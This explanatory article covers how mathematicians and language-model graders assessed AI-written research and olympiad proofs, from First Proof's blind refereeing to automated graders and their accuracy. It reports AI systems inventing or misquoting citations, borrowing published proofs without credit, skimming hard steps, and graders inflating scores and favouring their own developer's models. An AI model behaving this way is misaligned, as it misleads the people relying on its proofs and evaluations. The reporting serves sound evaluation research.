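Skipping plausible passages is much riskier for reviewers when the author is an AI, because a model has no career to protect. If a person submits the proof under their own name, conferences can hold that person responsible for errors. ICLR, for example, holds reviewers responsible for false claims in reviews they write with AI, and may reject the reviewers' own papers as a penalty.

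Human authors also keep thinking about their proofs after they submit them, which is how the *Inventiones* author found the mistake the referee had missed. A language model usually stops working on a proof once it has answered, so someone has to arrange a second look.

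## What happened when mathematicians refereed AI proofs blind?

In June 2026, thirty mathematicians refereed 39 AI-written solutions to research problems without knowing which AI system had written each one. The exercise was part of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Nature described it as the first test to combine research-level problems missing from the models' training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

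### A first batch without marks

First Proof began in February 2026 with ten questions from its organisers' own research, each with a proof of about five pages or less. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published the questions in *First Proof* and posted the answers in encrypted form. For about a week, anyone could try the questions with any AI system. The organisers had no grading scheme and hoped the experiment would help them work out how to grade. A question can have several correct proofs, so an expert has to read each one.

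Participants discussed the solutions on a message board, and their informal agreement was the only verdict. Nobody verified that the AI systems had worked alone. According to a statement quoted in the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, OpenAI ran its model "with limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. A correct proof from such a run doesn't show how much the model could have done by itself.

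### The rules in June

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. They gave each system 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each problem had a known proof that was at most eight pages long and that an expert had already refereed.

Three of the four systems were harnesses, programs that call language models many times to try ideas and check work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, and UCLA's Moonshot Harness relied mainly on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fourth system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro itself, with one prompt per problem. ProofCouncil had no solution to problem 6 because of server errors, which left 39 solutions to grade.

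The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so referees knew that an AI system had written every solution, but not which system had written each one. Two or three experts in the field read each solution and recommended one of four ratings. The editors then settled on a single verdict for each solution.

| Rating | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections are about style | Pass |
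| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Pass |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy needs significant work | Fail |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | Fail |

Some referees asked where the boundaries between grades lay. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician who knew the area repairing a proof that had an error or gap. The proof needed minor revisions if the referee would trust the repair without seeing it, and major revisions if the referee would want to check it.

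This test works only when the problem is hard for the person who would repair the proof, so it suits research problems but not olympiad ones. In the earlier prime-number problem, any mathematician could replace the unsupported sentence about "all larger primes" with a correct argument in minutes, and nobody would need to check it, so the solver who tried five primes would pass.

The editors also ruled that a comprehensible, correct proof should receive a verdict of minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations. A pass therefore meant that the mathematics was correct or easy to fix, not that a journal would publish the proof. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 passed even though it followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, and reused the paper's labels without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected the solution immediately.

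### What passed, and what it cost

| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

These scores are out of date, because newer models did much better in October. At the time, seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with six or seven problems. The uncertain seventh is presumably problem 6, which only ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved, though ProofCouncil might well have solved it without the server errors.

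UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed on the same five problems. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much, but it passed on two problems that ChatGPT alone failed. One of these was problem 5, whose solution impressed the referees. (The label 5A denotes this solution, since First Proof names each one by its problem number and a letter: A for ProofCouncil, B for UCLA, C for ChatGPT and D for Momus.)

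Problem 5 concerns a heat equation with random noise and an extra push that acts only where the temperature is zero. The question is whether the system can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The push is so concentrated that the usual methods did not seem to apply. A group of mathematicians took four to five weeks to prove that there is at most one equilibrium. ProofCouncil found an estimate that let it treat the push as a small disturbance and then use a classical argument. It also proved a stronger intermediate result than the mathematicians had. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, although it left some notation undefined.

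A solution could pass without fully answering the problem. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality always holds. The mathematicians who set it could prove the inequality only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, but suspect that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for *p* = 1/*k* and, apparently for the first time, for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. All three referees recommended minor revisions. Momus proved only the 1/*k* case, which other mathematicians had already proved, and wrongly guessed that the inequality always holds only for those values and zero. The editors rejected that solution.

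Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on the work behind problem 6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote an essentially flawless proof for $11. The comparison overstates the model's advantage, because Greene and McCoy also had to work out what to prove. On average, a ChatGPT solution cost about $12 and took about 40 minutes. Two or three experts then had to read each one, so at those prices grading a proof costs far more than generating it.

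### Four failures on one problem

Problem 4 asked for a proof that certain maps between four-dimensional boxes exist only if the boxes' side lengths satisfy one of two inequalities. All four solutions failed, each in a different way.

UCLA's solution (4B) proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. A grader who only checked whether each step followed from the last could have passed it. The grader has to compare the proved theorem with the original problem to see the fault.

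ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (4C) stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the problem and deduced the answer from it. It attributed this theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such statement.

Momus (4D) stated two false inequalities on its first page. One referee showed they were false by enlarging both boxes by a factor *c*. The left-hand sides grow like *c*⁴ and the right-hand sides like *c*⁵, so the inequalities cannot hold for boxes of every size. This kind of check takes a minute and doesn't require following the proof.

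ProofCouncil (4A) made real progress beyond the published literature, and its write-up made clear that it had not proved the result. One referee recommended major revisions and the other rejection, and the editors rejected it. Giving an honest partial solution the same verdict as an invented theorem makes sense when deciding whether to accept a proof, but a mathematician looking for ideas would much rather read ProofCouncil's attempt.

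### Invented and misquoted sources

Referees flagged missing or faulty references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. In at least 12, a reference was wrong or invented, or did not support the claim. How much these problems mattered depended on what the proof needed from the source. ChatGPT's solution to problem 2 passed even though it credited a smooth construction to the wrong paper, because another paper contained one, which made the fix easy.

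All three referees rejected ChatGPT's solution to problem 5 (5C) because it misquoted a source. The solution correctly stated that its argument needed a certain property to hold for every starting state, but the result it cited establishes the property only for almost every starting state, meaning all except a set of probability zero. The proof had to rule out a second equilibrium, and one could lie entirely within that exceptional set. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

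To catch this, a grader has to find the theorem, compare its conditions with how the proof uses it, and notice the word "almost". Checking that the source exists would not have revealed the problem.

ChatGPT's solution to problem 3 also depended on a lemma that was not in its sources. Referees saw that a slightly weaker version of the lemma would settle a form of an open conjecture. A specialist will be suspicious of a proof that attributes such a strong result to the literature, even before opening the reference. Momus's solution to problem 10 made up a definition and cited a paper older than the general concept being defined.

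Models had also invented sources in the first batch. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) summarises comments by the mathematicians who set the questions. On a topology question, models cited nonexistent lemmas and, in one case, a paper that apparently did not exist either.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tried to automate the checking, using the eight proofs from a weaker model mentioned earlier. Their citation checker matched names and titles against an archive of preprints, and accepted a reference that gave a real mathematician the wrong initials. It confirmed no references as invented, although every proof relied on an unsupported claim. A second tool searched for phrases such as "standard argument" and used a language model to judge whether the claims they accompanied needed support. All five claims it flagged were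 real faults, but they came from only four proofs. In most of the others, the weaker model had applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold, without using any such phrase.

### Recognising borrowed work

Three systems passed problem 2, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof of a similar result. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The passes therefore show that the systems could find and adapt a relevant proof, but not that they could have discovered one.

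A referee needs to know the literature to spot uncredited borrowing, because borrowed mathematics can be correct. One reviewer of UCLA's solution, evidently Schwartz himself, thought it "pretty shocking" that the bibliography cited older papers on the subject but left his out. On problem 1, referees recognised a technique of the logician Dan Turetsky in two solutions that did not mention him. They could not tell whether the systems had copied the technique or rediscovered it, but one referee pointed out that words in the problem also appear in the title of Turetsky's paper.

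### Easy steps in detail, hard steps in a sentence

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, referees repeatedly complained that the systems worked through routine steps meticulously but skimmed over the hardest ones. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 was pleasant to read but spent a long time on easy material. At the crucial step, it offered one vague paragraph, an appeal to standard arguments, and citations to important works unrelated to the claim. UCLA's solution to problem 9, which passed, included an explanation of the routine identity (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1.

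Experts tend to leave out the steps they find easy, but when these systems wrote only a short passage at a difficult point, it was more likely that the proof was missing. Referees usually check the hardest step first, and that works well here. So does the olympiad rule against giving points for busy work, because a grader who gave credit for each justified line would reward a proof like ChatGPT's for its padding.

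The complaint is a general impression, since nobody counted how often it applied.

### How often did the referees disagree?

The referees made 100 recommendations, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) transcribed in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. In that transcription, referees put the same solution at different levels in 9 of the 39 cases, never more than one level apart.

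| Solution | Referees' recommendations | Editors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Flawless, minor | Minor |
| 1B | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor |
| 1C | Flawless, minor | Minor |
| 4A | Major, reject | Reject |
| 7A | Flawless, flawless, minor | Flawless |
| 7B | Minor, minor, major | Minor |
| 7C | Flawless, minor, minor | Flawless |
| 7D | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor |
| 8A | Major, major, reject | Reject |

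The editors' own summaries describe the referees of 1B and 1C as unanimous, which would reduce the number of splits to seven.

The referees disagreed about whether a solution should pass only once, on 7B. They agreed that its mathematics was correct but that it was too badly written to publish. Under the rule about writing, it had to pass.

Only 2 of the 83 pairs of referees who read the same solution disagreed about whether it should pass. If the same recommendations had been assigned at random, roughly half the pairs would have disagreed. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) for pass or fail is about 0.95, compared with 0.34 for the NeurIPS committees in 2021. Leaving out Momus, with its nine unanimous rejections, barely changes the figure. It probably helped a lot that the referees judged mainly correctness and had a written rule for borderline cases.

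The referees disagreed about the presentation of 1A. One called the solution correct but found some statements hard to understand, and recommended minor revisions. The other noticed that a summary of the strategy was misleading, perhaps even false, but rated the solution essentially flawless because the proof didn't rely on the summary.

The disagreement over 8A was more substantial. ProofCouncil cited two papers for a key fact, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They had some ideas but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. The strategy can be saved with major revisions if the fact is true, but the solution may be worthless if it is false. The repair test can't settle this because it only separates minor revisions from major ones. Two of the three referees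 recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the solution.

The editors also gave 7C and 7D different verdicts, although the recommendations were the same. Both solutions passed, so the difference did not affect the headline scores, but it shows that the line between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" was partly subjective.

Referees agreed much less about what was wrong with a proof than about whether it should pass. When a referee recommended minor revisions, First Proof recorded whether the reason was citations alone or a mathematical error or gap. In 8 of the 17 solutions that passed, at least one referee flagged a mathematical fault while another found none that needed correcting. Some of these faults may have been misunderstandings. For example, a reviewer of 2B questioned a step that follows immediately from a textbook formula. Others were probably small errors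 that some referees missed or didn't think worth mentioning.

### Who checked the referees?

First Proof did not measure how often its referees were wrong. The editors could have slipped in a human proof with a planted error, or sent some solutions to a second group of referees, but Abouzaid and colleagues describe no check of this kind.

The high agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the referees met in person, could ask each other clarifying questions about the mathematics, and debated at least one verdict. One referee's mistaken explanation could have reassured another. Each referee also read several solutions to the same problem, so a mediocre solution might have looked better next to a terrible one.

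The referees also had limited time. The main meeting lasted two days, and they averaged just over three solutions each. Assuming eight-hour days, that is less than five hours per solution. The mathematicians Greiffenhagen interviewed averaged eight to ten hours on a paper, although many papers are much longer than First Proof's limit of 12 pages.

All this makes it hard to say how many of the 17 passes were false passes. First Proof published the solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs, so other mathematicians can look for errors the referees missed.

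### The third batch

In October 2026, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymised solutions. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). This improved on the single scale used in June, where a plagiarised proof and one with a small mathematical slip could both be graded "minor revisions".

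| System | Main models | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June, a count that apparently includes the problem ProofCouncil lost to server errors. The problems were different from June's, so the scores don't measure the improvement exactly, but the best system went from failing on several problems to failing on one.

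Costs fell too. GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36, or about $5 per correct solution. ProofCouncil solved two more problems, but its ten attempts cost $1,888, or about $210 per correct solution. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than the model did alone, so a harness can make results worse.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All its solutions contained major errors, and reviewers thought it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025.

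Citations had improved, but reviewers still found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Exposition was worse. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for it, even though nearly all of them were correct.

The organisers also began to penalise wrong answers, which they had not done in June. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and a system that submitted nothing scored zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should submit only when its proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

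Only Siege, a harness from Anthropic, abstained on some problems. It submitted solutions to five of the ten, and three were correct. Abstaining spared reviewers some wrong proofs, but Siege's submissions were still less reliable than GPT-6 Astra's, of which seven out of ten were correct. One batch is too small to show whether the penalty works.

First Proof plans a fourth batch for January 2027. Other researchers can run their systems on the old problems, but they rarely have 30 experts to grade the results. Jiang and colleagues, many of whom had worked on UCLA's June entry, built a new harness and counted ten passes on the second batch, including a partial answer to problem 3. The referees had passed only five of the earlier harness's solutions, but the two counts are hard to compare because the new harness used a newer model and had extra time on two problems, and language models, not mathematicians,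 judged its proofs. On the third batch the team reported nine solutions, but the final grading compared the harness's conclusions with the published answers without reviewing the proofs.

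## How well do language models grade proofs?

First Proof needed thirty mathematicians and a two-day meeting to grade 39 solutions, while the three cheap models in Grayzel's study graded 200 olympiad solutions for $1.73. This difference is a strong reason to have language models grade proofs, if their grades are accurate.

An automated grader is a language model prompted or trained to mark arguments written in ordinary language. It receives the problem and a candidate proof, and sometimes a marking scheme and a reference solution (a known correct solution). It returns a mark, usually from 0 to 7, and often a list of errors or a written justification.

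### From inflated marks to close agreement

In Petrov and colleagues' study of the 2025 USAMO, eleven models attempted each of the six problems four times, and two people marked every solution. The USAMO doesn't release official marking schemes, so the researchers wrote their own from solutions on Art of Problem Solving, an online forum for contest mathematics. They also had three models mark solutions, giving them the same schemes, a correct solution to each problem and an example of a marked script. The table shows average totals out of 42 for five of the eleven models, and the average over all eleven.

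| Author of the proofs | Human markers | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| All eleven | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

When grading proofs, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 often gave points for wrong or unjustified steps. o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the human markers did. It also ranked QwQ's proofs first, which the human markers had ranked near the bottom. o4-mini's marks were closer to the human marks, but after controlling for those marks, it gave 41% more points to proofs by models from OpenAI, its own developer.

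Some of the same researchers run MathArena, a site that tests models on new contests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how it graded the 2026 USAMO. Three models marked every solution as a jury, and people then reviewed all the solutions. These are the percentages of available points:

| Author of the proofs | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
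| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |

GPT-5.4's totals were within 0.6 percentage points of the final totals for all three models' proofs. Gemini and Claude still scored proofs too high. Favouritism towards their own proofs can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini inflated Claude's score by 19 points and its own by only 11. Weaker proofs also give a lenient grader more chances to award unearned points.

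The jury and the reviewers gave the same mark to almost every solution. But the reviewers were checking the jury's work rather than marking independently, so they may have let some doubtful marks stand. MathArena has also asked official juries to mark AI solutions to two undergraduate contests, the 2025 Putnam and Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer competition. The Schweitzer jury did not know that an AI system had written the solutions, which protects its marks from bias for or against AI.

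The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes another way of grading proofs for the 2026 IMO. A frontier model other than the proof's author audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. A proof earned 7 if it was complete and 0 if it left unproved any step the argument depended on, so nobody had to decide on partial credit. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. As models get better at contest problems, all-or-nothing marking loses less information about the best of them, but it still gives weaker models no credit for real progress.

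### Good averages, unreliable single marks

Google DeepMind used human and automated marking while preparing for the 2025 IMO. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's tests, including IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems split evenly into basic and advanced problems. The automated grader, ProofAutoGrader, is Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with the problem, the proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines.

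Across 14 publicly available models, ProofAutoGrader's average marks correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 of the company's internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

Language models did much worse on IMO-GradingBench, which tests graders on single proofs. It contains 1,000 solutions marked by human experts and sorted by mark into four categories: correct (7), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The most accurate model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 44.3% of the time.

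One reason for the gap is that errors on single proofs partly cancel in an average. Suppose a grader's typical error on one proof (one standard deviation) is 2 points, and its errors are independent. Over the 30 advanced problems, the typical error in a model's average mark is then only

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.37 \text{ points}$$

The 14 models' average human marks on those problems had a standard deviation of about 1.16 points, so the grader's averages would be expected to have a correlation with the human ones of about

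$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{1.16^2 + 0.37^2}} \approx 0.95$$

A grader that is typically off by 2 points on a single proof could therefore match the correlation that ProofAutoGrader achieved.

Another reason for the gap, according to Luong and colleagues, is that the graders in IMO-GradingBench saw only the problem and the proof, without a reference solution or guidelines. Averaging changed at the same time, so we can't tell from the two results how much each change contributed to the difference.

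Averages like these are good enough to distinguish Google's IMO system from GPT-5, since human markers gave them 65.7% and 20.0% of the advanced points, respectively. They are much less useful for choosing between similar systems. If two systems' true averages differ by 0.3 points, the imaginary grader above would put them in the wrong order about 28% of the time. Developers often have to choose between similar systems when they compare versions of one model. The 170 internal systems were probably more alike than the 14 public models, which may be why the correlation was lower for them.

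ProofAutoGrader also sometimes missed high-level logical errors and penalized correct but unconventional solutions. Luong and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to human marking, and human experts marked the entries on their public leaderboard.

### Half-finished proofs

Automated graders have the most trouble with proofs that deserve partial credit. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark solutions that people had already marked. One set came from MathArena's evaluations of the 2025 IMO and USAMO, with most of the solutions that scored zero removed to balance the set. The model was given only the problem, the solution and a general description of what each mark meant.

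On the MathArena solutions, the grader's average error was 2.3 points and its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.36. Its mark was within one point of the human mark 32% of the time. A grader that ignored the proofs and always gave the most common mark would have done so 56% of the time.

Yet the same grader was fairly good at telling complete proofs from incomplete ones. Its marking was poor because it almost never gave a mark below 3, so worthless attempts scored about the same as half-finished ones.

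A grader can reject a proof by finding one serious fault, but to give partial credit it has to judge how far the attempt has got and whether its approach could work. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that knowing a different solution may not help the grader make these judgments.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Its dataset, ProofBench (unrelated to Google's IMO-ProofBench), has 145 problems from six contests and 435 solutions by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Five experts shared the marking, which was out of 7. For the 41% of solutions marked by more than one expert, the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

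When o3 graded these solutions without a reference solution or a marking scheme, it gave proofs worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. It gave proofs worth 5 to 7 points an average of 0.8 points less than when it had both documents. The marks moved towards the middle of the scale, where olympiad schemes are designed to put very few scripts, so their total is a poor measure of how many problems a system solved.

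### Planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues made 48 doctored solutions from the 2025 USAMO, which are a harder test of partial credit than most collections of AI-written proofs. AI-written proofs tend to be either nearly complete or nearly worthless, but these solutions were meant to cover the whole scale. The researchers drew a target mark at random for each solution, then added errors to bring it down to that mark. An error in a fundamental step lost more points because later steps depended on it.

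With a reference solution and a marking scheme, none of the 14 models in the main comparison reached a QWK of 0.70, while the two experts reached 0.76 with each other. Without these documents, the best model scored 0.53. The documents raised QWK by only 0.06 on average. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with them because they often could not follow the reference solution and made things up.

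Ospanov and colleagues also designed MABGrader, a grader that considers every possible mark. It treats marking as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler choosing between slot machines.

For each mark from 0 to 7, a language model first writes a case for giving the proof that mark. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair one of these cases is on a scale of 1 to 5, which the program converts to a reward from 0 to 1. After rating every mark once, it chooses the next one to examine by finding the mark *g* with the largest value of

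$$\hat\mu_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

Here μ̂ is the mark's average reward so far, *N* is how many times the judge has rated it, *t* is the round number, and *c* sets how much to favour marks the judge has rarely rated. The researchers used *c* = 0.25 and 16 rounds.

Suppose that after eight rounds every mark has had one rating. A mark of 5 has a reward of 0.75, a mark of 2 has 0.5 and the rest have less. In round nine, the program examines 5 again because it has the highest reward. If the new reward is 0.5, the average for 5 falls to 0.625. In round ten, the value for 5 is about 0.625 + 0.379 = 1.00, while the value for 2 is about 0.5 + 0.537 = 1.04, so the program examines 2 next. In this way, it mostly examines the marks that still seem plausible.

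The next table compares MABGrader with a majority vote over 16 runs of Ma and colleagues' grading prompt. All the graders had the reference solution and marking scheme.

| Model | Majority QWK | MABGrader QWK | Majority bias | MABGrader bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
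| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |

Ospanov and colleagues report an average relative gain in QWK of 26.4% across the four models, although DeepSeek's model gained nothing. The other three had scored proofs much too high, and MABGrader removed most of that excess, but it made Qwen's model score them too low. Having to argue for a score of 1 or 2 may lead a model to look for faults it would otherwise overlook.

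MABGrader still made large errors. Its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to big mistakes, was between 1.96 and 2.65 points, compared with 1.09 between the two experts. The method resembles IMO coordination in that each possible score has an advocate, but one model writes all eight arguments and also judges them. If the model misses a fault, none of the arguments will mention it.

These results look much worse than MathArena's for the 2026 USAMO, but the studies used different graders and different proofs, and MathArena's reviewers had the jury's marks to start from. The planted errors also produced more solutions that deserved partial credit. GPT-5.4's success on the 2026 contest is therefore good evidence that it can mark typical AI-written olympiad proofs, but weaker evidence that it would correctly score a proof with a planted error.

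Training on proofs with planted errors can help small models grade better. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in many more solutions and trained two Qwen models on the results. The larger model's QWK rose from 0.36 to 0.47 with full materials, and its bias fell from +1.54 to +0.77. The training data included the 2025 USAMO problems, so some of the gain may not carry over to new problems.

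### Marking without a reference solution

A contest can supply a reference solution and a marking scheme, but a mathematician who asks an AI system to prove something new has neither. A grader can still read the proof and look for faults, but the models in IMO-GradingBench did this badly. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried an indirect check in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, reasoning that a correct solution should help someone solve similar problems.

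Their method needs some neighbouring questions with known answers. A language model receives the original question and one candidate solution, then tries to answer the neighbouring questions. The candidate's score is the share of attempts that succeed:

$$U = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{q=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{q,t}$$

There are *m* neighbouring questions and *T* attempts at each, and *v* is 1 if the attempt gives the right answer and 0 otherwise.

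One of their questions requires counting objects called left cells in a certain group of symmetries. The answer is 11,504. A plausible wrong solution counts the group's irreducible representations instead and gets 170. A neighbouring question requires the same count for another group. A model that copies the wrong solution's method will probably count the wrong objects again, so that solution should get a low score.

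Son and colleagues tested this on 70 research-level questions written by mathematics faculty. Each question had nine AI-written solutions, four of them correct. When GPT-OSS-120B graded the solutions directly, it ranked a correct one first 67.2% of the time, compared with 44% for random choice. Using the neighbouring questions raised the rate to 76.3%, with the same number of runs per solution.

The researchers examined 112 wrong solutions that had scored above average with direct grading but below average with the new method. Of these, 80 skipped steps that a reader would need to check the argument, and 35 relied on a named outside result without deriving it or stating its conditions. First Proof's referees complained about the same two habits. A grader that reads such a solution may accept it because it sounds expert, but a solver who tries to use its method has to work out the missing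 part.

The method works badly when the neighbouring questions are too easy, because the solver then succeeds even when given a bad example. On a set of contest problems, direct grading by GPT-OSS-20B put a correct solution first 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the new method. Good neighbouring questions are also expensive, and the researchers paid about $600 for each package of a question, its variants and their solutions. They had some success with variants written by a language model, but in that test another model decided which solutions were correct.

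A high score shows that a solution conveys a useful method, but the solution may not prove every step. A solver could learn the right formula from an argument that only checks examples. All of Son and colleagues' questions had short final answers, so their test doesn't show how well the scoring method would detect a gap in a pure proof.

MathArena's BrokenArXiv test avoids judging proofs. Its developers take statements from recent papers, alter them to make them false, and ask models to prove them. The grader only has to check whether the model claims to have a proof, and *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the grader was almost perfectly accurate. GPT-5.5 passed on 72% of the statements, but many models passed on fewer than 20%. The test measures how far a model's claim to have proved something can be trusted, though it can't establish that any particular proof is correct.

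### Provers that check their own work

A grader can also help a system write proofs by choosing between drafts or sending them back for revision. Ma and colleagues tested how well graders choose between drafts. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and human experts marked all 464. Their best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five marks from o3, which sees a reference solution and a marking scheme each time. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 4.62 for the best available proofs.

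When o3 could only mark each proof correct or incorrect, the proofs it chose averaged just 2.48. A pass-or-fail grader can't pick the best of several drafts that receive the same verdict. ProofGrader also did better than methods that compared drafts in pairs. But it relied on a reference solution, and someone who already has one seldom needs a new proof.

Other systems revise their drafts without outside help. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang designed a procedure in which a model looks for faults in its own solution and corrects them. Luong and colleagues' human markers scored Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without it:

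| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With self-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 55.2% | 69.5% |
| Advanced: 2025 USAMO | 33.3% | 52.4% |
| Advanced: altered 2024 IMO problems | 7.1% | 19.1% |
| Advanced: new problems | 15.9% | 17.5% |

Self-checking helped a lot on problems from known contests but hardly at all on the 18 new ones. The procedure also runs the model many more times, so the extra attempts may account for some of the gain. Each contest set has only six problems, so solving one or two more makes a large difference to the score.

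DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2 also has a model check proofs and revise them in response. MathArena ran another DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale, in this system on the 2025 Putnam. The official jury gave its solutions 86% of the points, which would have placed it among the top three human participants. This is strong evidence that the whole system works, but only indirect evidence about the checker, because a strong prover can score well even if its checker adds little.

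A self-check therefore can't replace an outside grade, especially if the developer has trained the prover to satisfy the checker. *AutoFyn Technical Report* used outside grading only after the system had finished, so no grade could influence a proof.

### Which olympiad practices help?

The marking scheme has the best evidence behind it. Ma and colleagues had six models grade ProofBench with different materials, and measured the average error in points:

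| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A marking scheme reduced every model's error by more than a reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme helped only o3, and by less than the margin of error. The choice of model mattered more than the materials, since GPT-4o with a scheme did worse than o3 with neither.

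The human experts had used the same schemes, so a grader given those schemes will share their decisions about what deserves a point, even where another scheme would be just as good. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme, its marks moved further from the experts'. Some of the improvement in the table is therefore closer agreement with the experts, and not necessarily better judgement.

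Mahdavi and colleagues' experiments suggest that schemes help for other reasons too, because their human markers had not used the grader's schemes. Their program sorts reference solutions by approach and finds the group closest to the proof. It then writes a scheme from the matching solution and marks the proof against it, much as an olympiad marker uses a separate list for each approach. On the MathArena solutions, adding a matching reference solution barely reduced the average error, from 2.32 to 2.27 points. Adding a scheme reduced it to 1.49, and a scheme based on milestones in the proof reduced it to 1.26.

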